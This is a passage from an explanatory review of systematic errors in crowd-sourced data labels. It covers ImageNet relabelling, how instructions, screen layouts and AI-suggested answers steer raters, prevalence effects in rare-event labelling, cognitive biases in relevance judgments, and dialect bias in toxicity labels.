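| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

All the models did poorly on the photographs in the last column, where their usual ranking is nearly reversed. The classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels did worst, as one would expect if they had learned some of the labelling errors.

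The models had also learned which object the official label was likely to name. In the class "desktop computer", 87% of the photographs also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. The new labels accept any valid answer, so predicting which one is official no longer raises a model's score. This helps to explain why EVA-02 gained almost nothing.

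### Errors in the corrections

The people who corrected ImageNet's labels may share errors of their own. Volkov and colleagues point out that their seven raters all had a European background and weren't wildlife experts. They had to look up some classes, such as the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear. They also all worked from the same table of definitions, which made them more consistent, but a mistake in one definition would affect every photograph in that class.

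The raters also saw labels suggested by software. At first, these were one image-recognition model's 20 most likely labels. In a second round of checks, still under way when the paper appeared, the suggestions came from language models that accept images. Models of this kind gained the most from the new labels, and some of that gain could come from raters accepting their suggestions. Experiments on AI-suggested labels have measured this kind of influence directly.

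The raters didn't simply follow the software, though. In an earlier test, they reconsidered difficult photographs on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time. It isn't clear from the test how many of those changes were corrections and how many were due to persuasion. To find out, someone would have to label the same photographs without seeing any suggestions.

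Evidence from outside the photograph is more convincing. One snake was officially labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the sidewinder. The raters traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which supported "sidewinder" without relying on anyone's ability to identify snakes by sight. Few of the 50,000 photographs can have been researched this thoroughly.

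ReImageNet also casts doubt on some of the earlier corrections. In 1,327 photographs, Tsipras and colleagues' raters had seen one object and given it a label other than the official one. EVA-02 matched the raters' label for only 16% of these photographs, but it matched ReImageNet's labels for 77%. So for many of these photographs, ReImageNet accepts a label that the raters had rejected. That label was probably often the official one, since EVA-02 usually reproduces the official labels. Side-by-side choice can correct errors caused by the yes-or-no question and still introduce others when raters don't know the classes well enough.

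### Datasets that reused the photographs or the method

Several benchmarks reuse ImageNet's photographs and labels, including any errors. ImageNet-C, for example, tests whether models can still recognise degraded versions of the photographs. Other benchmarks apply ImageNet's classes to new pictures. The closest copy, ImageNetV2, was built by repeating the original collection process, including the yes-or-no check.

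Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six benchmarks of the second sort without relabelling them, by looking only at photographs for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. The new ImageNet labels differed from that shared answer 4.7% of the time, while ImageNetV2's own labels differed from it 11.2% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference must come from bad labels. That amounts to about 436 mislabelled photographs among the 6,801 on which the models agreed.

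Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, but it could be too high. ReImageNet accepts several answers for a photograph and ImageNetV2 only one, so some of the 436 may have a correct label and a second object that the models named instead. Models also score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and if the ImageNetV2 photographs are harder, the models' shared answers will be wrong more often.

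The assumption of equal reliability is even harder to defend for two of the other benchmarks. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because models get them wrong, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. Volkov and colleagues themselves found that models are less accurate on drawings and other artificial depictions.

There is less evidence about datasets outside the ImageNet family. According to VentureBeat's *MIT researchers find systematic shortcomings in ImageNet data set*, Tsipras and colleagues said that other large image collections had followed a similar procedure. Their paper names PASCAL VOC, COCO and Places as collections that relied on automated searches and crowd labelling, but it doesn't measure the errors in them. PASCAL VOC is a doubtful comparison because it had only 20 classes, few enough for a rater to keep in mind, and Russakovsky and colleagues describe it as the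 work of a small group of annotators. The similar procedure is a reason to run the same test on COCO and Places, showing raters the labels first one at a time and then together.

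## How instructions, examples and suggested answers steer raters together

Raters on the same task usually see the same guidelines, examples and screens, and sometimes the same suggested answers. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, points out that guidelines can have a large influence because designers write them once and many raters read them. ImageNet's yes-or-no question was one such shared input. Other studies have varied the examples, screen layout or suggested answer and compared the resulting labels.

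### What counts as a dog

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked Mechanical Turk workers questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" about 40 images in eleven categories. Some categories were easy, such as ordinary dogs and airplanes. Others were debatable, including wolves and foxes, cartoon dogs, stuffed toys, robots and statues.

The researchers wrote two answer keys for each of three questions, which made six tasks. For the dog question, one key counted only real dogs. The other also counted wolves and foxes, because an imagined client wanted to train a system to avoid animals. They ran each task with five versions of the instructions. One had no examples and another had randomly chosen examples. The other three had examples of debatable cases, shown as pictures, as short descriptions such as "inanimate objects", or as both. Nine workers labelled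 each image under each version.

With random examples, accuracy on the debatable images was only 41.7% in a task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, and 42.2% in one that asked for "fake dogs", meaning wolves and foxes. On the easy images, accuracy was 98.6% and 86.8%, respectively. The paper describes the two low figures as majority-vote accuracy in one place and as worker accuracy in another. They are probably worker accuracy, since no whole number of correct majorities out of 40 or fewer images comes to 42.2%. But the majority clearly failed on some categories. With random examples, only 14.8% of answers about wolves and foxes matched the key, which is fewer than two out of nine on a typical image.

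The table shows how often answers matched the key that counted wolves and foxes as dogs.

| Category | Intended answer | No examples | Random examples | Pictures of debatable cases | Descriptions of debatable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves, foxes and similar animals | Yes | 37.0% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 74.1% |
| Stuffed toys | No | 22.2% | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Robots | No | 33.3% | 25.9% | 100% | 88.9% |
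| Statues | No | 18.5% | 29.6% | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| Cartoons | No | 62.2% | 57.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| All images | | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

Random examples didn't help on this task, although they helped on the other five, perhaps because they mostly confirmed the everyday meaning of "dog". Examples of debatable cases helped a great deal, and raters applied them to cases they hadn't seen. Raters who had learned that robots don't count got every stuffed toy right, even though no example covered stuffed toys. Raters would presumably generalize from a wrongly labelled example in the same way, though the experiment didn't include one. The gains were smaller where raters already understood the request. On the question about toy dogs, where the term meant children's toys, accuracy was 96.0% with random examples and 96.9% with descriptions of debatable cases.

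Pradhan and colleagues found the debatable cases by asking other workers to search the web for images that the question didn't clearly cover. The researchers then labelled some of these images and added them to the instructions. One worker submitted an image of a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", which taught the researchers that the term also refers to small breeds.

Most of the wrong answers in this study reflect a different definition of "dog" from the client's, not factual mistakes. Whether a stuffed toy counts as a dog, for example, depends on what the client wants the labels for. The low accuracy on wolves and foxes suggests that most raters recognised the animals and said they weren't dogs, since a rater who mistook a fox for a dog would have been marked right under this answer key. Pradhan and colleagues instead attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of telling these animals apart from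 dogs. The study shows that raters can share a default reading of a question that differs from the client's, and that extra votes won't reveal the difference.

### Examples that writers imitate

Crowd workers also write questions for benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, and the examples in their instructions can narrow what they write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 benchmarks, which contained about eight examples per task. For each benchmark, they identified the most common wording pattern in the examples and searched for it in the crowd's questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the crowd's questions. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the crowd's test questions.

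These figures don't show how much the examples changed, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration and some of the other patterns are as broad as "what is". A small comparison by Parmar and colleagues gives a better idea. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the benchmarks, from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a benchmark about tracking who or what a text refers to, 32% of questions asked for a name when the instructions had examples, compared with 8% when they didn't. These numbers are rough because there were only ten participants, but both differences are large.

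Questions that begin with "how long" aren't errors, but researchers go wrong when they take the score on a narrow set of questions as a measure of a broader skill. On seven of the benchmarks, small language models averaged 56.4 points on test questions with the common pattern and 52.4 on the rest. When their training data contained only questions with the pattern, the gap grew, with averages of 55.9 and 42.2. Larger models had smaller gaps, so current models may be much less affected. The questions without the pattern may also be harder.

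### The same tweets on different screens

Designers choose examples to teach raters, but they often choose a screen layout for convenience. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether layout affects labels. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples first, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

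| Arrangement | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

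The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it's also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that raters may have picked one suitable option and moved on. Because the hate speech button came first, this would explain the low rate of offensive labels better than the low rate of hate speech labels. Seeing both options together may also have made raters concentrate on the difference between them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also didn't include a version with the buttons reversed, so it doesn't measure the effect of button order.

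The order of the questions mattered most when raters went through all their tweets twice, once for each question. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second, possibly because they were tired by then. When the two questions alternated, order made little difference. But an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise found a large effect with the questions on two screens. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The size of the effect therefore seems to vary a lot between studies.

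These differences had a modest effect on trained models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, on the labels from each arrangement and tested the models on new tweets with labels from all five. Accuracy, averaged over yes and no items, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language, with the lowest result from the single-screen labels, and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the others, though one might expect them to if each layout had led raters to use a different standard.

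These tweets have no answer key, so nobody can say which layout gives the right rate of hate speech. But because the assignment was random, the differences show that the layout affects the rate. A project that uses one layout throughout influences all its raters in the same way, and collecting more labels won't reduce that effect.

### What raters saw just before

Earlier items can also affect a judgment. In one experiment in Beck's thesis, raters judged a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. If everyone sees the items in the same order, this contrast pushes all the labels for an item in the same direction. Shuffling the order separately for each rater turns most of this effect into noise that averaging can reduce.

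*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) used a different random order of texts for each person rating how subjective they were. One rater noticed giving lower scores after a run of very subjective texts. Such order effects may explain some of the disagreement between raters. A fixed order might have increased agreement by distorting everyone's ratings in the same way.

Beck also reports that raters became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. Shuffling the tweets doesn't remove changes like this, but it spreads them across all the tweets, so the overall rate of these labels falls slightly instead of falling most for whichever tweets come last.

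Raters' own experiences can also influence their judgments if the task brings those experiences to mind. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 raters whose task drew on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for 44 raters in a control group. Their labels for each item also varied more, so a group's average can shift even as its members agree less. Because harm is partly a personal judgment, the higher ratings aren't necessarily worse.

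### Suggested answers

Many projects now have software propose a label that people then check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how these suggestions change the labels people choose. They mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five crowd workers read each excerpt and chose every theme that applied from a list of 20, such as "not wanting to get the virus". A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw themes proposed by a 2023 version of GPT-4, either as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer screen.

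In the control group, only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 proposed were chosen by a majority of raters, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. The share chosen by all five raters was 8% in the control group, but 38% when the themes were already highlighted. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect. The suggestions didn't save time, though raters who saw them felt more confident.

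Using these labels to evaluate GPT-4 would inflate its score. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous themes and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions could also change a study's substantive findings. "Basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest themes in the control group's labels, with 4 excerpts, but the raters with suggestions assigned it to 19.

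The labels in this experiment depended heavily on what the software proposed, and every rater of an excerpt saw the same proposals, including any that were wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because there was no expert answer key, themes overlap, and someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one that a suggestion would have brought to mind.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose raters are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question. Software now suggests an answer that is right for 90% of items. Each rater has a 40% chance of accepting the suggestion without thinking, and otherwise judges independently as before. When the suggestion is right, a rater's chance of being right is

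0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88,

and when the suggestion is wrong, it is

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

When all raters see the same suggested answer, the average rater's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the accuracy of a nine-rater majority falls from 98% to 94%. When the suggestion is wrong, the majority is right only 45% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. If each rater instead received a separate suggestion, with independent errors, individual accuracy would still be 84%, but the majority would be right 99% of the time.

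There is some evidence that suggestions change the kind of errors people make. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a 2010 study of grammatical labelling found that errors were more systematic when people corrected software's labels than when they labelled without software.

Beck and colleagues tested which wrong suggestions people catch. They showed 2,784 people the same ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value supposedly extracted by an AI, and raters had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the values and planted errors in some of them. Experts had already established the right answers.

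Raters caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors where the value broke a definition in the instructions. If nine raters judged independently at these rates, a majority would catch about 99% of the wrong-digit errors but only about 11% of the definition errors. Majority voting would therefore miss most of the errors that require understanding the rules.

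The experiment can't show whether the suggestions caused this, because it had no group without them, and raters might have misapplied the definitions anyway. Responses to one table support that possibility. The suggested value was correct, but seeing why required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of raters accepted it. Deference to the AI can't explain those rejections, so a shared misunderstanding of the rules is more likely.

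The experiment isolates the effect of extra work, because the researchers randomly required half the raters to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These raters rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference after a statistical model adjusted for raters' characteristics. Still, when accepting a suggestion takes less work than rejecting it, all raters have the same reason to accept.

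Raters who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters didn't help either. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, but attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about these people may be responsible.

To separate the effect of suggestions from the difficulty of the task, researchers need people to label comparable material with and without suggestions, and they need an answer key for both sets. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind, in which annotators started either from scratch or from software's analysis. Beck counts this work among studies that describe both a potential for better, cheaper labels and a risk of bias. That is compatible with the calculation above, in which suggestions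 make the average rater more accurate but the majority less accurate.

### Settling a convention or spreading a mistake

For many labels, it is not a flaw that guidelines make raters agree, since that is their purpose. Facts about dogs don't settle whether a robot dog belongs in a dataset, so someone has to choose, and the people who will use the labels are entitled to do so. When Pradhan and colleagues added examples and raters stopped counting robots as dogs, the instructions worked as intended.

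A convention also makes new mistakes possible. Once the emissions task defined which values count, a rater who accepted a value that didn't meet the definition was wrong, even if the definition was somewhat arbitrary. Guidelines can also contain factual errors. If they described a polecat as a mink, raters who followed them carefully would agree on the wrong species.

The reply doesn't work for screen layouts. In Kern and colleagues' study, raters applied the hate speech label more broadly when they answered the two questions in separate passes, even though the definitions stayed the same. The layout therefore influenced the labels unintentionally and did not clarify what the terms meant.

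Suggested answers are harder to classify, because software may apply a consistent standard of its own. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, community workers had written the list of themes, so it was up to them to decide what "health education and support" covered. GPT-4's use of that theme had an F1 of only 0.20 when compared with the control group's, but 0.76 when compared with that of raters who saw its suggestions as text. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have understood the theme differently. If so, the raters moved towards a definition that nobody on the project had chosen. But the change was an improvement if GPT-4 was applying the community workers' definition better than the control group did. The community workers could settle this by labelling some of the excerpts themselves, without seeing the suggestions.

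## How mental shortcuts and rare categories bias a whole crowd

Even with clear instructions and a neutral interface, raters take mental shortcuts, and many take the same ones. One shortcut is to judge an item partly by how often its category has appeared before. This causes the prevalence effect, in which people miss more cases of a category when it is rare and over-report it when it is common. Crowd projects often look for rare things, such as tumours or fraud, so the effect can bias all their raters toward missing them.

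### A higher threshold for rare categories

In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips describe a 2005 experiment in which people searched images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

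Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such misses. The rater may be worse at telling the categories apart, or may demand more evidence before saying yes. Let H be the share of real cases to which the rater says yes, and F the share of other items to which the rater wrongly says yes (false alarms). The function z turns each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

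where d′ measures the ability to tell the categories apart and c is the threshold for saying yes. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a positive one favours no.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may indicate publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

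For one rater working alone, a higher threshold can be sensible. Suppose that 10% of cells are cancerous and that a rater has a d′ of 2. With a neutral threshold, the rater gets 16% of cells wrong. The threshold that minimises errors is

c = ln(0.9/0.1)/2 ≈ 1.1,

which cuts the overall error rate to 7%. But the rater now misses 54% of the cancerous cells. If seven independent raters all use this threshold, their majority misses 59%, whereas with neutral thresholds it would miss only 1.5%. Each rater has already allowed for the rarity of cancer, and the vote in effect allows for it seven times. The missed cells are errors of fact, even though each rater follows a reasonable policy.

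### When a larger crowd misses more

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, looked for this problem in data from 96 students. The students had classified 300 images of white blood cells as either blasts (abnormal cells associated with acute leukaemia) or other cells. Three specialists had supplied the gold labels. In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the other, 57 students started at 50%, then moved to either 10% or 90%. The students knew the percentage before each block and got no feedback during the main task.

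To simulate a crowd, the researchers drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority answer. They repeated this 100 times. As blasts became more common, both individuals and crowds missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. At prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, the crowd still made fewer errors of both kinds than the average individual.

When 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Crowds missed more, and their miss rate rose as the researchers increased crowd size from one to seven. False alarms rose in the same way when 90% of the images showed blasts. Epping and colleagues explain this by the fact that majority voting increases the error rate when each rater is usually wrong. But 51.1% is barely above half, so if every blast had the same chance of being missed, a majority of seven would miss only 52.4%. The effect on a real crowd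 also depends on how the misses are spread across images, since some blasts are much harder to recognise than others.

Trueblood (2019), in *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making*, describes a similar test with 19 medical laboratory professionals. They too raised more false alarms when 90% of the cells were blasts. To find out why, the researchers used a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. A rater who expects blasts may start closer to the "blast" boundary before seeing the image, or may read every image as slightly more blast-like. Trueblood attributes the students' bias to their starting point and the professionals' bias to how they read the images. *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021), a later article on these experiments, describes the difference between the two groups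 as one of degree.

### How raters learn that a category is rare

When a category becomes rare, raters can start to over-report it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people on Mechanical Turk whether coloured dots were blue. The dots ranged from blue to purple, and the share from the blue half fell from 50% to 10% during the task. When the 51 participants learned after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue as blue became rare. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. The researchers suggest that feedback draws attention to false alarms, which make up more of the errors when targets are rare. People without feedback may notice that they keep saying no and compensate by saying yes more often.

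With medical images, removing the feedback seems to weaken the prevalence effect without reliably reversing it. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people distinguished skin cancers from moles on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete to label medical images. With feedback, they missed more cancers when the prevalence was 20% than when it was 50%. Without feedback, prevalence made no reliable difference to their threshold for reporting cancer. Feedback also affected the next set of 80 images, so raters who had learned that cancer was rare remained reluctant to report it.

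Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found much the same for both novices and experts who identified blood cells without being told the prevalence. The students in Epping and colleagues' data had no feedback, but knowing the percentages was apparently enough.

Many crowd platforms train raters and check their accuracy by mixing gold-labelled items into the work and telling raters whether they got them right. If positive cases are rare among the gold items, this feedback can also bias every rater towards answering no.

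### Changing the feedback and the form of the answer

Epping and colleagues tested two remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs. All of them labelled blood cells from a set in which 20% were blasts. A third of the images they saw came from a separate gold-labelled set and came with feedback. Blasts made up 20% of these gold images for half the groups and 50% for the other half. The researchers also had some groups answer yes or no and others use a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Performance on the gold images determined who won the cash prizes.

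When 20% of the gold images were blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which made the two error rates much more similar. The feedback may not explain the whole change, because a third of the images came from the gold set, and balancing that set also raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%.

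Balanced feedback isn't always better either. With four other cells for every blast, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds as many errors as a four-point fall in the miss rate removes. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer blasts makes sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is in medicine.

The researchers then combined nine answers per image. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the crowd still missed 28% of them with yes-or-no answers. It missed far fewer when the researchers averaged nine probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a blast, although individuals had similar miss rates with both forms of answer. Estimates of 45% and 2% both count as "no" in a vote, but the 45% estimate raises an average much more.

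### Recalibrating the crowd's probabilities

Probability answers also allow a correction after the fact. If crowds tend to say 36% for images that are blasts 75% of the time, a platform can learn this from its gold images and adjust the other labels. Epping and colleagues used the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β,

where p is the original probability and f the corrected one. Both sides use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The number β moves all the answers up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the gold labels.

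When 20% of the gold images were blasts, correcting each rater's answers separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%, and the average of nine corrected answers still missed about 55% of the blasts. Applying the formula again, this time to the crowd's averages, reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

In one of the datasets without the crowd-level correction, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. None of the images in the lowest group, which averaged about 10%, were. Taking α = 3 and β = 2.8 as an illustration, an average of 36% has log-odds of −0.575, and

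3 × (−0.575) + 2.8 ≈ 1.07,

which corresponds to a probability of about 75%. An average of 10% becomes 2%. The correction leaves the images in the same order, so for a yes-or-no decision it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for "blast" from 50% to 28%.

Epping and colleagues suggest that correcting raters one by one is unreliable because each sees only a modest number of gold images. Averaging probably also contributes to the crowd's bias. A well-calibrated rater with weak evidence stays close to the 20% base rate. Suppose nine such raters, judging independently, each say 36%. Each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 0.25 to 0.5625. Together, their evidence would justify 99.7%, but their average is still 36%. Real raters share some of their errors, so their combined evidence is weaker than this, but their average can still fall well short of the probability that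 evidence supports.

The researchers also trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the gold labels on new images. The networks largely reproduced the crowd's pattern of errors. When 20% of the gold images were blasts, networks trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Networks trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest. However, the networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so those probabilities may need their own correction.

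Changing the voting rule can also lower the threshold, without using probabilities. In some countries, two readers check each mammogram, and one reader's suspicion is enough to send it for further review. In Kunar and colleagues' laboratory version of this task, pairs working in separate rooms missed substantially fewer tumours than single readers. The pairs' combined answers had a lower threshold for reporting a tumour, but the pairs were no better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

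### Four shortcuts in judging search results

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) deliberately triggered four other mental shortcuts. Workers on Mechanical Turk read web pages, news stories and medical articles and decided whether each was relevant to a search topic. Experts had already judged the same documents, and workers agreed with them about 80% of the time in the ordinary version of the task.

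The ambiguity effect occurs when missing information puts people off an option. To create it, Eickhoff added three nearly useless facts about each document: its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". Workers judged 59% of documents relevant when these facts were given, but 44% when they were shown as "unknown".

In the anchoring test, workers first judged relevance from those three facts alone, then saw the document and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. Accuracy didn't drop when workers saw the document first and the three facts later, so the early guess seems to have caused the loss.

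The bandwagon effect is the tendency to follow other people's choices. Workers who saw invented vote counts tended to side with the supposed majority. Even real counts reduced accuracy from 80% to 76%, because later workers followed early mistakes.

In the decoy test, workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. An irrelevant document came first in 12% of rankings when the third document was unrelated to it, and in 35% when the third document resembled it but matched the topic less well.

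Eickhoff then used each version of the task to label 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers per pair. Eickhoff also used the labels to rank search systems that had entered past research competitions. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the crowd's labels and the experts' labels put the systems in the same order. The figures are averages over eight competitions.

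| Version of the task | Labels matching the experts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 0.86 |
| Ambiguity | 70% | 0.74 |
| Anchoring | 63% | 0.65 |
| Bandwagon (real vote counts) | 69% | 0.74 |
| Decoy | 71% | 0.76 |
| Majority vote over the four biased versions | 69% | 0.74 |

The biased labels also made poor training data. On news stories, a ranking program trained on the anchored labels scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for one trained on the ordinary labels. A standard keyword formula that needed no training scored 0.25.

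Pooling labels from the four biased versions didn't restore accuracy: the pooled labels matched the experts 69% of the time. If each version had supplied one label per document and their errors had been independent, a majority vote with random tie-breaking would have matched the experts about 76% of the time. Some of the shared errors may come from documents that are hard to judge in any version. Eickhoff argues that common safeguards, such as qualification tests and gold questions, may not stop errors that the task itself causes, but the experiments didn't test those safeguards.

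The prevalence effect has the strongest evidence of changing the crowd's answer and not just individual answers, because Epping and colleagues compared majorities of different sizes with gold labels. Eickhoff's pooled vote shows that the four shortcuts together can make the combined answer worse, but not how much each contributes. Missing information pushed workers towards "not relevant" on average, a bias that voting can't be expected to cancel. When raters can see earlier votes, one early mistake can spread to later raters. The decoy drew many more people to a wrong document, but the relevant one was still the most common first choice, so a vote would usually still have picked it.

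Anchoring on one's own guess may harm a majority's answer less than individual answers, unlike anchoring on a suggested answer that everyone sees. If workers' early guesses differ at random, the majority of nine independent workers who are each right 67% of the time would be right 86% of the time.

### Checking a task before it starts

In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) adapted a list of 12 questions from business psychology to help researchers spot such problems in advance. The questions include whether raters can see other people's judgments and whether they might focus too much on a particular reference point. The researchers recommend going through the list before collecting labels, while they can still change the task, and then testing for the biases it flags.

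In one task, 109 workers rated the viewpoint of search results about zoos or social networks. Workers' own opinions correlated with their average ratings (0.27), and their first rating correlated with the average of the rest (0.31). These correlations are evidence about individual workers, whose opposite opinions could cancel out in the crowd's combined answer. The second correlation may not reflect anchoring, because someone who habitually gives high ratings would also give a high first rating.

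In a second round, Draws and colleagues removed ambiguous search results and hired workers with better records. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.21 to 0.79, and both correlations were close to zero. But the items, the topics and the workers all changed, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Also, a project that needs labels for ambiguous items can't leave them out.

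## How shared background shapes toxicity labels

Prevalence and anchoring can affect almost any rater. Other influences depend on which dialects raters know, where they live and what they believe, so these influences shift a whole crowd's labels in one direction only when its members have similar backgrounds. Researchers have studied them mostly in labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "hate speech", which platforms use to train automatic moderation. Raters who disagree about such labels may have understood a post differently, or understood it the same way but judged it by different standards.

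### Ordinary words that sound like insults

Many Black Americans and some other people speak African American English. Some of its everyday expressions sound rude to outsiders. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered both sentences into Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowd labels. The dialect version received a toxicity score of 95%, and the other received 6%. Speakers of the dialect also use a slur in friendly ways, though it remains offensive when outsiders say it.

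Raters who don't know a dialect may misread a sentence without realising it, but some notice the difficulty. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a rater who had labelled tweets without training reported a confidence of only 2 out of 5 because much of the African American English was hard to understand.

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. In the smaller one, at least three workers sorted each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the larger one, five workers sorted each of about 100,000 tweets into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Software estimated from the vocabulary the probability that each tweet was in African American English, using patterns learned from 60 million tweets and census data on where they came from. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive"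 in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

Misreading by raters would produce such a correlation, but so would a real difference between the tweets. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet isn't inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Even if the assumption holds for tweets in general, it may not hold for these collections. The smaller one came from searching Twitter for words on a list of hate speech terms, so its dialect tweets were probably ruder than most.

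Sap and colleagues then trained a model on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. The model trained on the smaller collection marked as offensive 46.3% of the dialect tweets that raters had not considered offensive. For tweets in "white-aligned" English, whose vocabulary is typical of white Americans, the figure was 9.0%. The other model wrongly marked 26.0% of dialect tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

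These mistakes are counted against the raters' own labels, so they add to any errors already in the labels. The problem did not show in overall accuracy, because the first model classified 94.3% of dialect tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones. With so many false alarms, its accuracy on dialect tweets could be that high only if raters had labelled at least 87% of them offensive. A model trained on such a collection can easily learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

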